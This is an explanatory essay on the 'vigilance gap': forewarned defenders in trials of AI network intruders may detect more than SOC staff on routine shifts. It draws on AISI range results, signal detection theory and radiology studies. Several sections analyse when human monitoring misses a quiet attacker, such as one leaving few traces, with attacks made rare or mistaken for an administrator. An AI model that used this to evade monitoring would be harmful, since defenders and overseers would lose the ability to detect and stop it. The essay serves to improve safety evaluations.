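# Do defenders who expect an attack detect more? Exercise vigilance, routine security operations and trials of AI intruders

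## How AI attackers are tested against human defenders

AI developers, governments and security companies test how well AI models can break into computer networks. The testers typically give a model a starting position on a test network and a goal, such as obtaining an administrator's password, and record how far it gets. Many of these tests measure only the model's attacking ability, because nobody is defending the network. In some, people or defensive programs watch the network while the model works, and the testers also record whether and how quickly the defenders notice the intrusion.

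Human defenders in a trial of an AI attacker usually know that an attack is coming. Staff who protect a working organisation have no such warning and must sort through a stream of mostly harmless alerts, often with few colleagues on shift and other duties to attend to. If people who expect an attack detect more attacks, the trial will overstate how often defenders would catch the same AI on an ordinary working day. The size of this effect, if it exists, matters to anyone who uses such trials to judge how dangerous a model is.

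### From intrusion to detection

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's networks and computers for attacks and responds to them. Some organisations run their own and others hire an outside company. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes how a SOC works. The organisation exports data from its live systems to a separate platform, where the team looks for malicious activity before it acts. He added that setting up a SOC is slow and often expensive, partly because the organisation must first settle legal questions and policies.

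Suppose an intruder signs in to an employee's laptop late one evening, using the employee's stolen password. The intruder copies other users' passwords stored on the laptop and uses one to reach a file server. Five things have to go right for the SOC to stop this.

1. A computer records the activity. The laptop and the server write log entries for the sign-in, the program that copied the passwords and the connection between the two machines. Many organisations also run endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on individual computers that records activity in more detail, raises alerts, and can block a program or isolate the machine. If nobody installed EDR on the server, the record has a hole in it.
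2. A tool raises an alert, which is a message that some activity may be malicious. The sign-in itself may raise none, because the password was correct. The copying of passwords is more likely to match a rule.
3. Someone looks at the alert. It joins a queue, and an analyst or a program makes the first decision on whether it deserves investigation. This decision is called triage. At a busy time the alert may wait until morning, or an analyst may close it on the strength of its title.
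4. That person recognises an attack. Administrators sometimes run tools that look much like an intruder's, so the analyst has to work out whether this employee, on this laptop, had any reason to do so.
5. Someone with authority acts. Cutting off a file server stops the work of everybody who uses it, and the analyst on the night shift may not be allowed to take that decision alone.

Identifying an attack achieves little unless defenders act on it in time. *The Case for Practicing Response Before You Need It* (2026), by SpecterOps, a US company that simulates attacks for clients, gives an example from the company's own work. A client's security staff correctly identified the traffic that the simulated attackers were using to control compromised machines. However, the staff's procedure for blocking the internet domain involved took 24 to 48 hours, and by then the attackers had moved to a new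 domain and carried on unnoticed. The defenders would have succeeded in a trial that measured only whether they identified the attack, but failed in one that measured whether they expelled the intruder.

Expecting an attack can matter most where a person has to look, recognise or act. When EDR blocks the intruder's program automatically, forewarning makes no difference at that moment because no one needs to be alert. But forewarning can also improve automated detection, because staff who know that a trial starts on Monday can spend the week before it turning on extra logging and tightening the rules that raise alerts.

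### Announced trials and no-notice assessments

Security professionals were testing defences with simulated attacks long before AI could carry them out, and AI assessments use the same terms. A red team attacks while a blue team defends, often on a cyber range, a simulated network built for exercises and tests, where mistakes don't harm a real business.

Defence Cyber Marvel, a UK Ministry of Defence exercise, is a typical announced trial, meaning one in which the defenders know that an attack will come in a stated period. According to Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, blue teams defended their assigned networks against red teams for five days in February 2026. A separate white team scored the defenders on attack detection, system availability, incident reporting and system restoration. Everyone on the blue teams knew the dates, and many had taken optional training beforehand.

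In a no-notice assessment, a red team attacks a working organisation's own network without warning the defenders. A few insiders, called trusted agents, know about the test. They authorise it and can stop it if it threatens something important or if the defenders are about to call the police. The analysts on shift are meant to treat the intrusion as they would any other.

SpecterOps sells two kinds of simulated attack. Its "red team engagement", which it calls measurement, runs without the defenders' awareness where possible. In its "red team exercise", which it calls practice, defenders know about the simulation and respond in real time. The company asks that responders in the exercise be "fully engaged throughout, not half-watching while doing other work". That is sensible advice for training, but routine monitoring largely lacks this level of attention. An AI assessment with forewarned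 defenders therefore uses the practice format to take a measurement.

Alex Hornberger of the US Defense Information Systems Agency warned in December 2026 that scheduled exercises with human red teams risk becoming compliance drills and provide only a snapshot of an organisation's security, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats*. He recommended continuous testing. He was discussing the timing of tests in general, and did not estimate how much better a team performs when it knows the date in advance.

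### Why AI assessments are adding defenders

Early tests of AI hacking were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the contestant exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, has recognised the limits of these challenges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) wrote that they represent defensive monitoring poorly, and gave this as one reason for building more realistic ranges that include defensive tools.

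Ranges for testing AI attackers were built before defenders were added to them. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. AISI therefore could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

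When a trial has no penalty for triggering alerts, an AI intruder may scan every machine on the network and try hundreds of passwords. If it succeeds, testers learn very little about whether it could have done so quietly.

Undefended ranges were also becoming too easy. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and had solved the institute's other range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The institute described both ranges as small, undefended networks and said it was adding active defences. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* still listed the lack of active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for triggering alerts as gaps.

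The research organisation RAND reached a similar position from its own experiments. People without much expertise had almost never solved its harder capture-the-flag challenges, even with the help of 2025 chatbots. When RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents in 2026, the agents solved every one in under an hour, for less than US$20 in all. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, concluded that relevant assessments likely need to include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They added that such assessments cost considerably more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. The results may depend just as much on the defenders' state of mind.

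As of early December 2026, AISI appears to have published no results from a range with live defenders, but it has published results from a much harder range without them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Zero Energy ran automated endpoint protection, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that it had no SOC and no incident response by humans or AI. In the stolen-password example, this would mean that software could flag the intruder's actions but nobody would read the alerts.

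Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, likewise said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* also reports his view that such attacks would be detectable, which helps only if the defenders react in time. Much of the remaining reassurance therefore depends on human defenders, whom the test did not include.

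Other groups have begun to include defenders in their tests, and some use AI for both sides. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares AI attackers' success with and without AI defenders on the same infrastructure, and in *Synthetic APTs* (2026) the AI defender starts monitoring thirty minutes before the AI attacker begins. The consultancy Booz Allen ran models against a defended network and scored them from the network's logs, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Fewer tests use human defenders, and those that do can involve very few people. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) includes a comparison in which five people with experience of log analysis faced an automated attacker.

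### The vigilance gap

Take one attack and let defenders face it under two sets of conditions. In an announced trial they catch it in some share of runs, D(trial). In routine work they would catch it in some other share, D(routine). The vigilance gap is the difference:

vigilance gap = D(trial) − D(routine)

A positive gap means the trial overstates detection. The attack is the same in both settings, but the defenders' situation differs in several ways: whether they expect an attack, how many other alerts they have to handle, how many of them are on shift and what other work they have. An experiment that varies only the warning therefore measures only part of the gap.

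Small lapses can add up to a large drop in detection. In an invented example, computers record everything the intruder does, and the tools raise an alert for 80% of attacks. Each of the three human steps (looking, recognising, acting) succeeds 95% of the time in a trial and 80% of the time in routine work. The defenders then catch 0.8 × 0.95³, or about 69%, of attacks in the trial, and 0.8 × 0.8³, or about 41%, in routine work. The share of attacks caught is about 28 percentage points lower in routine work, although the success rate of each human step is only 15 points lower.

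The gap shrinks if the intruder is noisy. If defenders get five independent chances of this kind during one intrusion, they catch nearly 100% of intruders in the trial and about 93% in routine work, a gap of 7 points. In practice the chances are not independent, because an analyst who has explained away one alert will tend to explain away the next, and short staffing affects every alert that night. The true gap after five chances should therefore lie between 7 points and the gap for a single chance. This suggests that the size of the vigilance gap depends on how much evidence the attacker leaves. A clumsy attacker may get caught either way, so the trial will mislead most about an attacker who leaves few traces.

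An overstated detection rate makes the AI look less dangerous than it is. In the single-chance example, the intruder goes undetected in 31% of trial runs and 59% of routine ones, so relying on the trial would underestimate successful intrusions by nearly half. Developers and governments might then release a model more widely, or spend less on safeguards, because they overestimate the protection an ordinary SOC offers. The error matters more as attacks get cheaper. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security. At that price, an attacker can afford to target many organisations and keep access to any that fail to notice.

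Defenders in a trial could also detect less than a SOC would in routine work. SOC staff know their own network, so they may recognise that a particular server never receives connections at night, or phone an employee whose account shows odd activity. Defenders brought in for a trial face an unfamiliar network and sometimes unfamiliar tools. The five participants in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* could consult one dashboard and send predefined actions through a simple web form. A short trial also gives defenders a few hours or days to detect an intruder, while a SOC has many more opportunities if the intruder stays in its network for weeks.

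The effect on response is again in the opposite direction, because defenders on a simulated network can disconnect a server on a hunch without disrupting a real business. One SpecterOps client blocked an entire cloud storage service after spotting suspicious traffic, disrupted its own business, and had to reverse the decision while it worked out a narrower response. Staff who have been through something like that may well hesitate the next time, but they have no reason to hesitate in a simulated trial.

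## Why expecting an attack should raise detection, in theory

Forewarned defenders may catch more attacks because they try harder. But signal detection theory gives a reason to expect a vigilance gap even between defenders who are equally skilled and try equally hard. The theory is a mathematical account of how people and machines make yes-or-no decisions from unclear evidence. Radar researchers did much of the early work on it, and psychologists later applied it to perception and memory.

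### Sensitivity and the criterion

Suppose an analyst opens the alert about copied passwords from the earlier example. The program ran late in the evening, which is odd, but the employee may have asked the IT department for help. The analyst sums up this evidence as a single number, x, which is higher the more suspicious the activity looks.

The value of x varies among harmless activities, because administrators sometimes do unusual work at odd hours, and it varies among attacks too. The standard version of the theory treats each group as a bell curve with the same spread. The harmless curve is centred on 0 and the attack curve on d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"). The distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations, is the analyst's sensitivity. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the analyst can only guess, while at d′ = 4 they hardly overlap.

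The analyst also needs a criterion, the value of x above which to report an attack. The hit rate is the share of the attack curve that lies above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve above it. Lowering the criterion raises both rates. The theory separates how well observers can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, regard this separation as perhaps the theory's greatest strength.

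Where the criterion should go depends on the prevalence, p, which is the share of inspected items that are real attacks, and on the cost of each kind of error. The analyst should report an item when ignoring it has the higher expected cost. That happens when the attack curve at x is more than b times as high as the harmless curve, where

b = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

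For two bell curves of equal spread, the ratio of the heights at x is e^(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to b and solving for x gives the best criterion:

x* = d′/2 + ln(b)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the curves, which is the right place if attacks and harmless items are equally common and both errors cost the same. The second term moves the criterion up when attacks are rare or false alarms are expensive, and down when misses are expensive. For an analyst with d′ = 2, the formula gives these approximate results:

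| Share of items that are attacks | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50 | 1.34 | 75% | 9% |

The analyst is equally good at telling attacks from harmless activity in every row. In the second row, 100 of 10,000 items are attacks, and the analyst catches 10 of them while raising about 5 false alarms. Despite missing the other 90, the analyst is making the best possible decisions, given how harmful misses and false alarms are assumed to be. With the first row's criterion, the analyst would catch 84 attacks but raise nearly 1,600 false alarms.

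For an organisation, the third row is probably the realistic one, because missing an intruder does far more harm than investigating a harmless alert. But the analyst on the night shift faces different consequences. Waking a manager over nothing has immediate consequences, while a missed intrusion may not come to light for months, if at all. In a trial, everyone learns within days who missed what, and a false alarm disturbs no real business. A trial therefore tends to lower the criterion by changing the consequences of errors as well as the prevalence of attacks.

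### What the model leaves out

The formula gives the best criterion, which people don't necessarily use. Locke and Robinson note that observers commonly move their criterion less far from the midpoint than they should. If the analyst in the second row moved it only halfway, the hit rate would be about 44% instead of 10%, and the drop from the first row would be 40 percentage points instead of 74. The table's figures therefore illustrate how large the effect could be. There is little doubt about its direction, since Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 experimental comparisons and found that observers demand more evidence when targets are rare.

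People also do not know p. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* explains that observers rely, not necessarily consciously, on subjective estimates of the quantities in the model. Notice of an attack works by changing their estimate of p. An analyst who believes that a network is never attacked may miss more attacks than the formula predicts, even if attacks on it are fairly common.

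More seriously, the model covers one judgement about one item, with a fixed amount of evidence. A real analyst can fetch more logs, ask a colleague or telephone the employee. The analyst can also fail to open the alert, so there is no x to compare with any criterion. The model also omits tiredness and the time each decision takes.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

A prevalence of 1% may be too high. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated how the rarity of attacks affects an automated detector. He assumed a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Only 20 of the million records, or 2 in 100,000, would then belong to an attack.

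The share of alerts that are real follows from Bayes' theorem, where H is the detector's hit rate and F its false-alarm rate:

share of alerts that are real = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Suppose the detector flags every attack record and wrongly flags only 1 harmless record in 100,000. It raises 20 real alerts and about 10 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alerts are real. If it flags only 70% of the attack records, that share falls to about 58%. But if it flags every attack record and wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 1,000, which still sounds very accurate, it raises about 1,000 false alerts and only about 2% of its alerts are real. Missing some attack records affects this share much less than wrongly flagging more harmless ones, because there are so many more harmless records.

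People tend to overlook this arithmetic when they judge a detector by its accuracy alone, a mistake that statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson expected that if few alerts were real, the installation's one security officer, who "probably has other duties", would quickly learn to ignore them all. He had no experiments on computer security to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. He also cited an early account of the vigilance gap, a 1948 observation that an attacker should try to get past an alarm system during normal operation because staff who are used to false alarms will be laxer.

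He acknowledged that his prevalence figure was a guess, and he treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect. Correcting these simplifications would not solve the detector's problem, since if intrusions were rarer than he guessed, an even smaller share of alerts would be real. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) concluded that the problem remained. Only measurements can show how many alerts real SOCs handle.

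Axelsson's result gives the p that a human analyst should use. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) says that when an automated alarm sounds, the relevant prevalence for the person working with it is the probability of a real signal given the alarm. This is higher than the raw prevalence if the alarm is better than chance. An analyst doing triage should therefore consider the share of alerts that are real, not the share of log records that show an attack. With d′ = 2 and misses and false alarms equally bad, the best criterion yields a hit rate of about 91% when two-thirds of alerts are real, and about 17% when 2% are.

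The same arithmetic shows how much announcing an attack can raise detection. Axelsson's installation suffers two intrusions a day, which is closer to a trial than to most organisations' routine. Suppose instead that a SOC's tools raise 100 false alerts a day, and that an attack comes on one day in 100 and adds two real alerts. Without a warning, the chance that any given alert is real is about 1 in 5,000. If the analysts learn that an attack will come today, it rises to 2 in 102. If they also move to a quiet cyber range with only five false alerts a day, it rises to 2 in 7. With d′ = 2 and a miss counted as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the hit rates at the best threshold for each situation are about 10%, 84% and 99%.

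In this invented case, the warning accounts for most of the rise in detection, but the quiet network also contributes, and an ordinary announced trial does not separate the two effects. The drawback of a low criterion, more false alarms, is also harder to see on a quiet network. At a hit rate of 99%, the analysts would report nearly 70% of harmless alerts as attacks. That means three or four false alarms a day on the range and about 70 a day at the SOC, where investigating them might well delay the response to the real attack.

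Axelsson had a related worry about simulated networks. In tests run for DARPA, the US military's research agency, detectors caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to them, but their false-alarm rates did not rise correspondingly. He suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. A cyber range whose simulated employees behave predictably would likewise make human defenders look more accurate than they are.

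### How notice can help

One way notice of an attack can raise detection is by lowering the analyst's criterion, which makes the analyst readier to call the same evidence an attack. This takes no extra time or skill.

Expecting an attack can also make people look harder. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance*, a review of research on visual search, describes the decision to stop searching as a balance between saving time and missing the target, and says it depends largely on what people know about the odds. An analyst who is sure there is an intruder in the network has good reason to open one more log. If that log provides a second, independent piece of evidence as good as the first, d′ rises from 2 to about 2.8. At a prevalence of 1%, and with misses and false alarms counted as equally bad, the hit rate at the best criterion then rises from 10% to about 42%, while the false-alarm rate stays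 close to 0.1%. Extra effort therefore catches more attacks with far fewer added false alarms than lowering the criterion would, as long as people have time for it.

Defenders often have more time in a trial because the organisers provide more staff for each alert. One analyst with 100 alerts in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each, while five analysts sharing 20 alerts have two hours for each. This effect is separate from expectation, since an organisation could hire the same people without announcing an attack. But an organisation that knows the date can cancel leave and clear the diary for a week, which it cannot do all year.

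Finally, advance notice can speed up the response. The person authorised to disconnect a server can be in the room or on call, and can agree beforehand on what would justify doing so. This helps defenders stop an attack but not recognise it.

Expecting an attack does not improve automated recording and blocking unless someone changes their settings. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) applied the same kind of cost analysis to detection software and showed that its best setting depends on the costs of mistakes and on how likely an intrusion is. A well-run team that learns of a coming attack therefore ought to make its tools more sensitive. If it does, the trial measures the tools at a setting that would produce too many false alerts for everyday use.

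The detection rate alone does not show which of these routes produced a trial's result. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this point about experiments on sustained attention. Detection can fall because sensitivity falls, which brings more false alarms, or because the criterion rises, which brings fewer. The reverse holds for an improvement. If forewarned defenders catch more attacks but also report many more harmless events, they have probably lowered their criterion, and a working SOC could not handle that many false alarms. If their false alarms stay level, the improvement more likely came from effort or staffing. A trial would therefore have to record false alarms and include plenty of harmless activity. At the false-alarm rate in the table's second row, an analyst makes about one false report in 2,000 harmless items, so a range with a few dozen harmless events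 would have too few to show a difference.

### Why the gap depends on the attacker

Expectation matters less when an intruder is easy to recognise. With d′ = 4 and misses and false alarms weighted equally, the optimal threshold gives a hit rate of 98% at a prevalence of 50% and 80% at a prevalence of 1%. For an analyst with d′ = 2, the same drop in prevalence lowers the hit rate by about 74 percentage points.

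The number of traces matters as well. If each trace gives the defenders an independent chance q of detecting the intruder, then n traces give them a chance of 1 − (1 − q)^n. Suppose q is 0.5 in a trial and 0.15 in routine work:

| Chances of detection | Caught in the trial | Caught in routine work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15% | 35 points |
| 3 | 88% | 39% | 49 points |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80% | 20 points |
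| 20 | nearly 100% | 96% | 4 points |

With these low routine rates, the gap in detection between the trial and routine work widens and then narrows as the intruder leaves more traces. It is largest at about three traces, when forewarned defenders will usually have detected the intruder and the others usually won't have. An intruder that leaves more traces still has longer to act in routine work, because the first detection comes on average at about the seventh trace, compared with the second in the trial. By the seventh, the intruder may already have achieved its goal.

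The calculation also assumes that defenders act on the first trace they recognise. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) shows why they may prefer to wait. It models how many times an employee must touch a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract intruders, before defenders treat that employee as malicious. Among the designs considered that met the required detection rate, acting on the first touch gave a false-detection probability of at least 63%. Waiting for a second touch lowered that minimum to 28%. Where false detections did little harm, as in a trial, acting on the first touch gave the lowest modelled loss in six of nine cases. If routine defenders wait for a second trace and forewarned ones do not, defenders would catch 46% of intruders who leave ten traces in routine work, against 99.9% in the trial.

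Repetition helps less still if the misses are correlated, meaning that a defender who has missed one trace is more likely to miss the next. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the formula for two intrusion detection programs, A and B, that face the same unknown attack:

chance that both miss = (A's miss rate × B's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. Littlewood and Strigini argue that independence is hard to justify and rarely, if ever, correct. Some attacks are hard for every detector, and heavy traffic strains both programs at once. Choosing detectors with different weaknesses reduces the covariance and could in principle make it negative.

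If one analyst checks the same activity twice, the two results are likely to be more alike than those of two different programs, because an analyst who has settled on an innocent explanation tends to keep it. An AI intruder that finishes within an hour would also face the same people in the same state of alertness throughout, whereas a slower one would have to get past several shifts.

A small covariance between misses can remove much of the benefit of repeated chances to detect an intruder. Suppose that in routine work analysts always mistake half of all intruders for administrators, but have a 30% chance of recognising each trace left by the other half. The average chance per trace is still 15%. The probability of missing two traces in a row is 74.5%, compared with 72.25% if the chances were independent, so the covariance is 0.0225. But after ten traces the analysts catch 49% of intruders,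 rather than the 80% expected if the chances were independent, because they never detect the half that look like administrators. If forewarned analysts question the innocent explanation every time and keep their independent 50% chance per trace, their lead over routine analysts after ten traces is 51 points, compared with 20 in the table.

Correlation between detections narrows the gap when the tools cause it. Suppose that 20% of intruders use only machines that record nothing, and that the average chance of detecting each trace remains 50% in the trial and 15% in routine work. If each intruder leaves ten traces, defenders then catch 80% of intruders in the trial and 70% in routine work. Defenders who expect an attack still cannot find activity that was never recorded, unless they used the warning to turn on logging.

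## Experiments on rare targets and on people who know they are being tested

Signal detection theory predicts that people will miss more attacks when attacks are rare, but only experiments can show how many more. The most useful experiments come from outside computer security. Researchers have compared how radiologists read X-rays at work and in a laboratory, how drug-testing laboratories handle declared and disguised test samples, and how often hospital staff clean their hands with and without an inspector watching. Most of the results suggest a vigilance gap, but several radiology studies found no effect or the opposite effect.

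### Searching for rare targets

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the best-known experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. *The message matters* (2024) cites about ten papers that report the effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the targets when no more than 10% of images contain one.

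Habit may be part of the cause. People who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row begin to answer faster, sometimes before they have found the target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* calls this a motor response bias and says it explains the effect in some circumstances. An analyst who closes one harmless alert after another with the same two clicks could easily develop the same habit.

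According to current theory, as summarised in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, people looking for rare targets detect only the most visible or most typical ones. The paper tested whether rarity reduces detection of threatening targets, such as snakes, less than detection of harmless ones, such as rabbits. It found no evidence that searchers prioritise threats. If the same holds for security alerts, an analyst doing routine work would still recognise a typical intrusion but would be more likely to miss an unusual one, however dangerous it was.

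Detection also depends on how precisely people know what they are looking for. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 observers searched at the same time for specific objects and for anything that belonged to certain broad categories. When only a fifth of the targets came from the broad categories, observers missed 37.5% of those targets and 5% of the specific ones. The difference disappeared only when the broad targets were four times as common as the specific ones. A SOC looks for anything malicious, which is a very broad category. Defenders in a trial may know much more, for example that the intruder is an AI agent that starts on an ordinary employee's computer and is trying to get an administrator's password.

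Stressing the importance of rare targets helps people find them, but only to a limited extent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards for different targets made people quicker and more accurate at finding rare ones. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

### Losing attention during a long watch

People also miss more targets the longer they keep watch, which is a separate effect from rarity. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 clock test, observers watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

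Mackworth's signals disappeared almost at once, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. The review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts vigilance experiments with medical screening, where an image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Most security alerts also stay in a queue until somebody deals with them. An analyst's attention may well fade during a night shift, but Mackworth's results are a poor guide to how many alerts the analyst will misjudge by the end.

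The decline alone would also not create a vigilance gap. Defenders in an announced trial who watch for eight hours without a break should tire as routine staff do. The decline would cause the trial to overstate detection only if the trial had shorter watches, more frequent breaks or more staff than routine operations.

### Rare attacks in an email job

One experiment has tested the prevalence effect with simulated cyberattacks. Participants did a simulated clerical job involving 300 emails that contained sensitive personal information, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages they received were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Across the three rates, accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

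At the 1% rate, each participant faced only three attacks, so the result depends on averages across people and is weak evidence about any individual. Participants were also doing office work with security as a side task, whereas a SOC analyst's main job is to look for attacks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the employees whom attackers try to deceive than about the staff who watch for intruders.

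The experimenters concluded that as automatic filters block more attacks, the remaining ones become rarer and the people behind the filter become more likely to miss them. Tools that discard harmless events have the opposite effect, because they raise the share of real attacks among the events that reach the analyst, as Axelsson's arithmetic showed. EDR software does some of both, so installing it could make the analyst's task easier or harder.

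The experimenters also considered whether an attacker could exploit the effect by making attacks rare enough that people stop noticing them. An AI intruder has little opportunity to do this in a trial that lasts a few days.

### Cancers hidden in routine screening

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) comes closest to measuring a vigilance gap. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms (breast X-rays), half of them from women with cancer, to the routine work of a US hospital's screening service. Each planted case had a fictitious name and a plausible record, and went to one of the service's 14 radiologists, who had 5 to 30 years of experience. The cases arrived slowly enough to raise the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case.

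Nine months after the last of these readings, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours, knowing that this was an experiment.

| | Routine screening | Laboratory session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers reported | 70% | 88% |
| Healthy cases reported as suspicious | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d′) implied by these rates | 1.4 | 1.8 |

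The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. This gap of 18 percentage points is closer to the 9-point drop in the earlier calculation where a miss was 50 times as bad as a false alarm than to the 74-point drop where the two were equally bad. That fits a profession that takes missed cancers very seriously.

The last row of the table is calculated from the other two rates with the standard formula. If the radiologists had kept a d′ of 1.4 in the laboratory and only reported cancer more readily, with false alarms in 27% of healthy cases, they would have found about 77% of the cancers. By this estimate, a lower criterion explains about 7 of the 18 percentage points, and better discrimination explains the rest. The split is very rough because the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. Longer or more careful searching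 could account for the better discrimination, and Evans and colleagues note that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare.

The gap is also imprecise. Each cancer was read only once in routine work, so the 30% figure comes from 15 misses in 50 readings. Sampling error alone could move it by about 13 points in either direction.

Evans and colleagues could not change prevalence without changing anything else. If they had planted enough cancers in the clinic to reach 50%, or even 10%, the radiologists would have noticed at once. Recreating the clinic's prevalence in the laboratory would have required thousands of healthy cases. At the speed of the laboratory session, each radiologist would have needed about 150 hours to read 5,000 cases containing 50 cancers. Designers of AI trials face the same difficulty if they want human defenders to see a realistic ratio of harmless activity to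 attacks.

The comparison therefore combines the effects of rarity, of knowing about the test and of leaving the clinic. This is a weakness in an experiment on prevalence, but it matters less for estimating the vigilance gap, because an announced trial also changes all three together.

Evans and colleagues doubted that motivation explained the result, because they expected radiologists to try harder for apparently real patients than for a laboratory exercise. Defenders in an AI trial may have more reason to try hard, since colleagues and employers will see the score. The radiologists in the clinic had a little forewarning, because they had consented to take part in a study and the researchers told anyone who tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case that it was planted. If this made them more alert, the study understates the gap.

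The cancers that the clinic missed were mostly visible. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15, and at least one reader found each of the other 8. The researchers had rated 6 of the 7 cancers that every reader found as difficult, compared with 3 of the other 8. The sample is very small, but the results suggest that expecting cancer helped readers find difficult cases as well as obvious ones. Expecting an attack may similarly help defenders detect intruders who leave faint but recognisable traces.

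### Studies that found no effect of prevalence

In *Systematic review*, Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011) looked for evidence on whether research conditions change how doctors read medical images. They screened more than 11,000 abstracts and found only three studies that varied how common disease was. In one of them, Egglin and Feinstein (1996) had six radiologists look for blood clots in images of the lungs' arteries. The radiologists found 60% of the clots when a fifth of the cases had one, and 75% when three-fifths did.

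The other two came from Gur and colleagues, who found no effect of prevalence on accuracy. In their 2003 study, 14 readers examined chest X-rays over 18 months. The share of images with a given abnormality varied from 2% to 28%, and the readers did not know the share. The experiment was large for the field, and the abnormalities were subtle.

It measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which may explain the result. An ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every criterion a reader could adopt. The area under it measures how well the reader can tell abnormal images from normal ones, and it does not change when the reader merely becomes more or less willing to report an abnormality. For example, an ideal reader with d′ = 2 who regards misses and false alarms as equally bad would find about 70% of the abnormalities at a prevalence of 28% and about 17% at a prevalence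 of 2%, but the area under the curve would be the same.

Boone and colleagues note that Gur and colleagues did not address sensitivity, which in medicine means the hit rate. A second analysis in 2007 of the same readings found that readers' confidence ratings changed with prevalence, which Evans and colleagues consider consistent with a shift in the criterion. But the review by Boone and colleagues gives contradictory directions for this change, so it does not settle whether rarity made the readers more reluctant to report.

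In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues showed 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest images twice, 15 of which were abnormal. Before each viewing, the researchers told most of the radiologists to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal images. This comes close to testing the effect of notice alone, because the images and the surroundings stayed the same. The researchers found no evidence that the expectation affected the experts' skill at interpretation, according to Health Imaging's *Radiology*.

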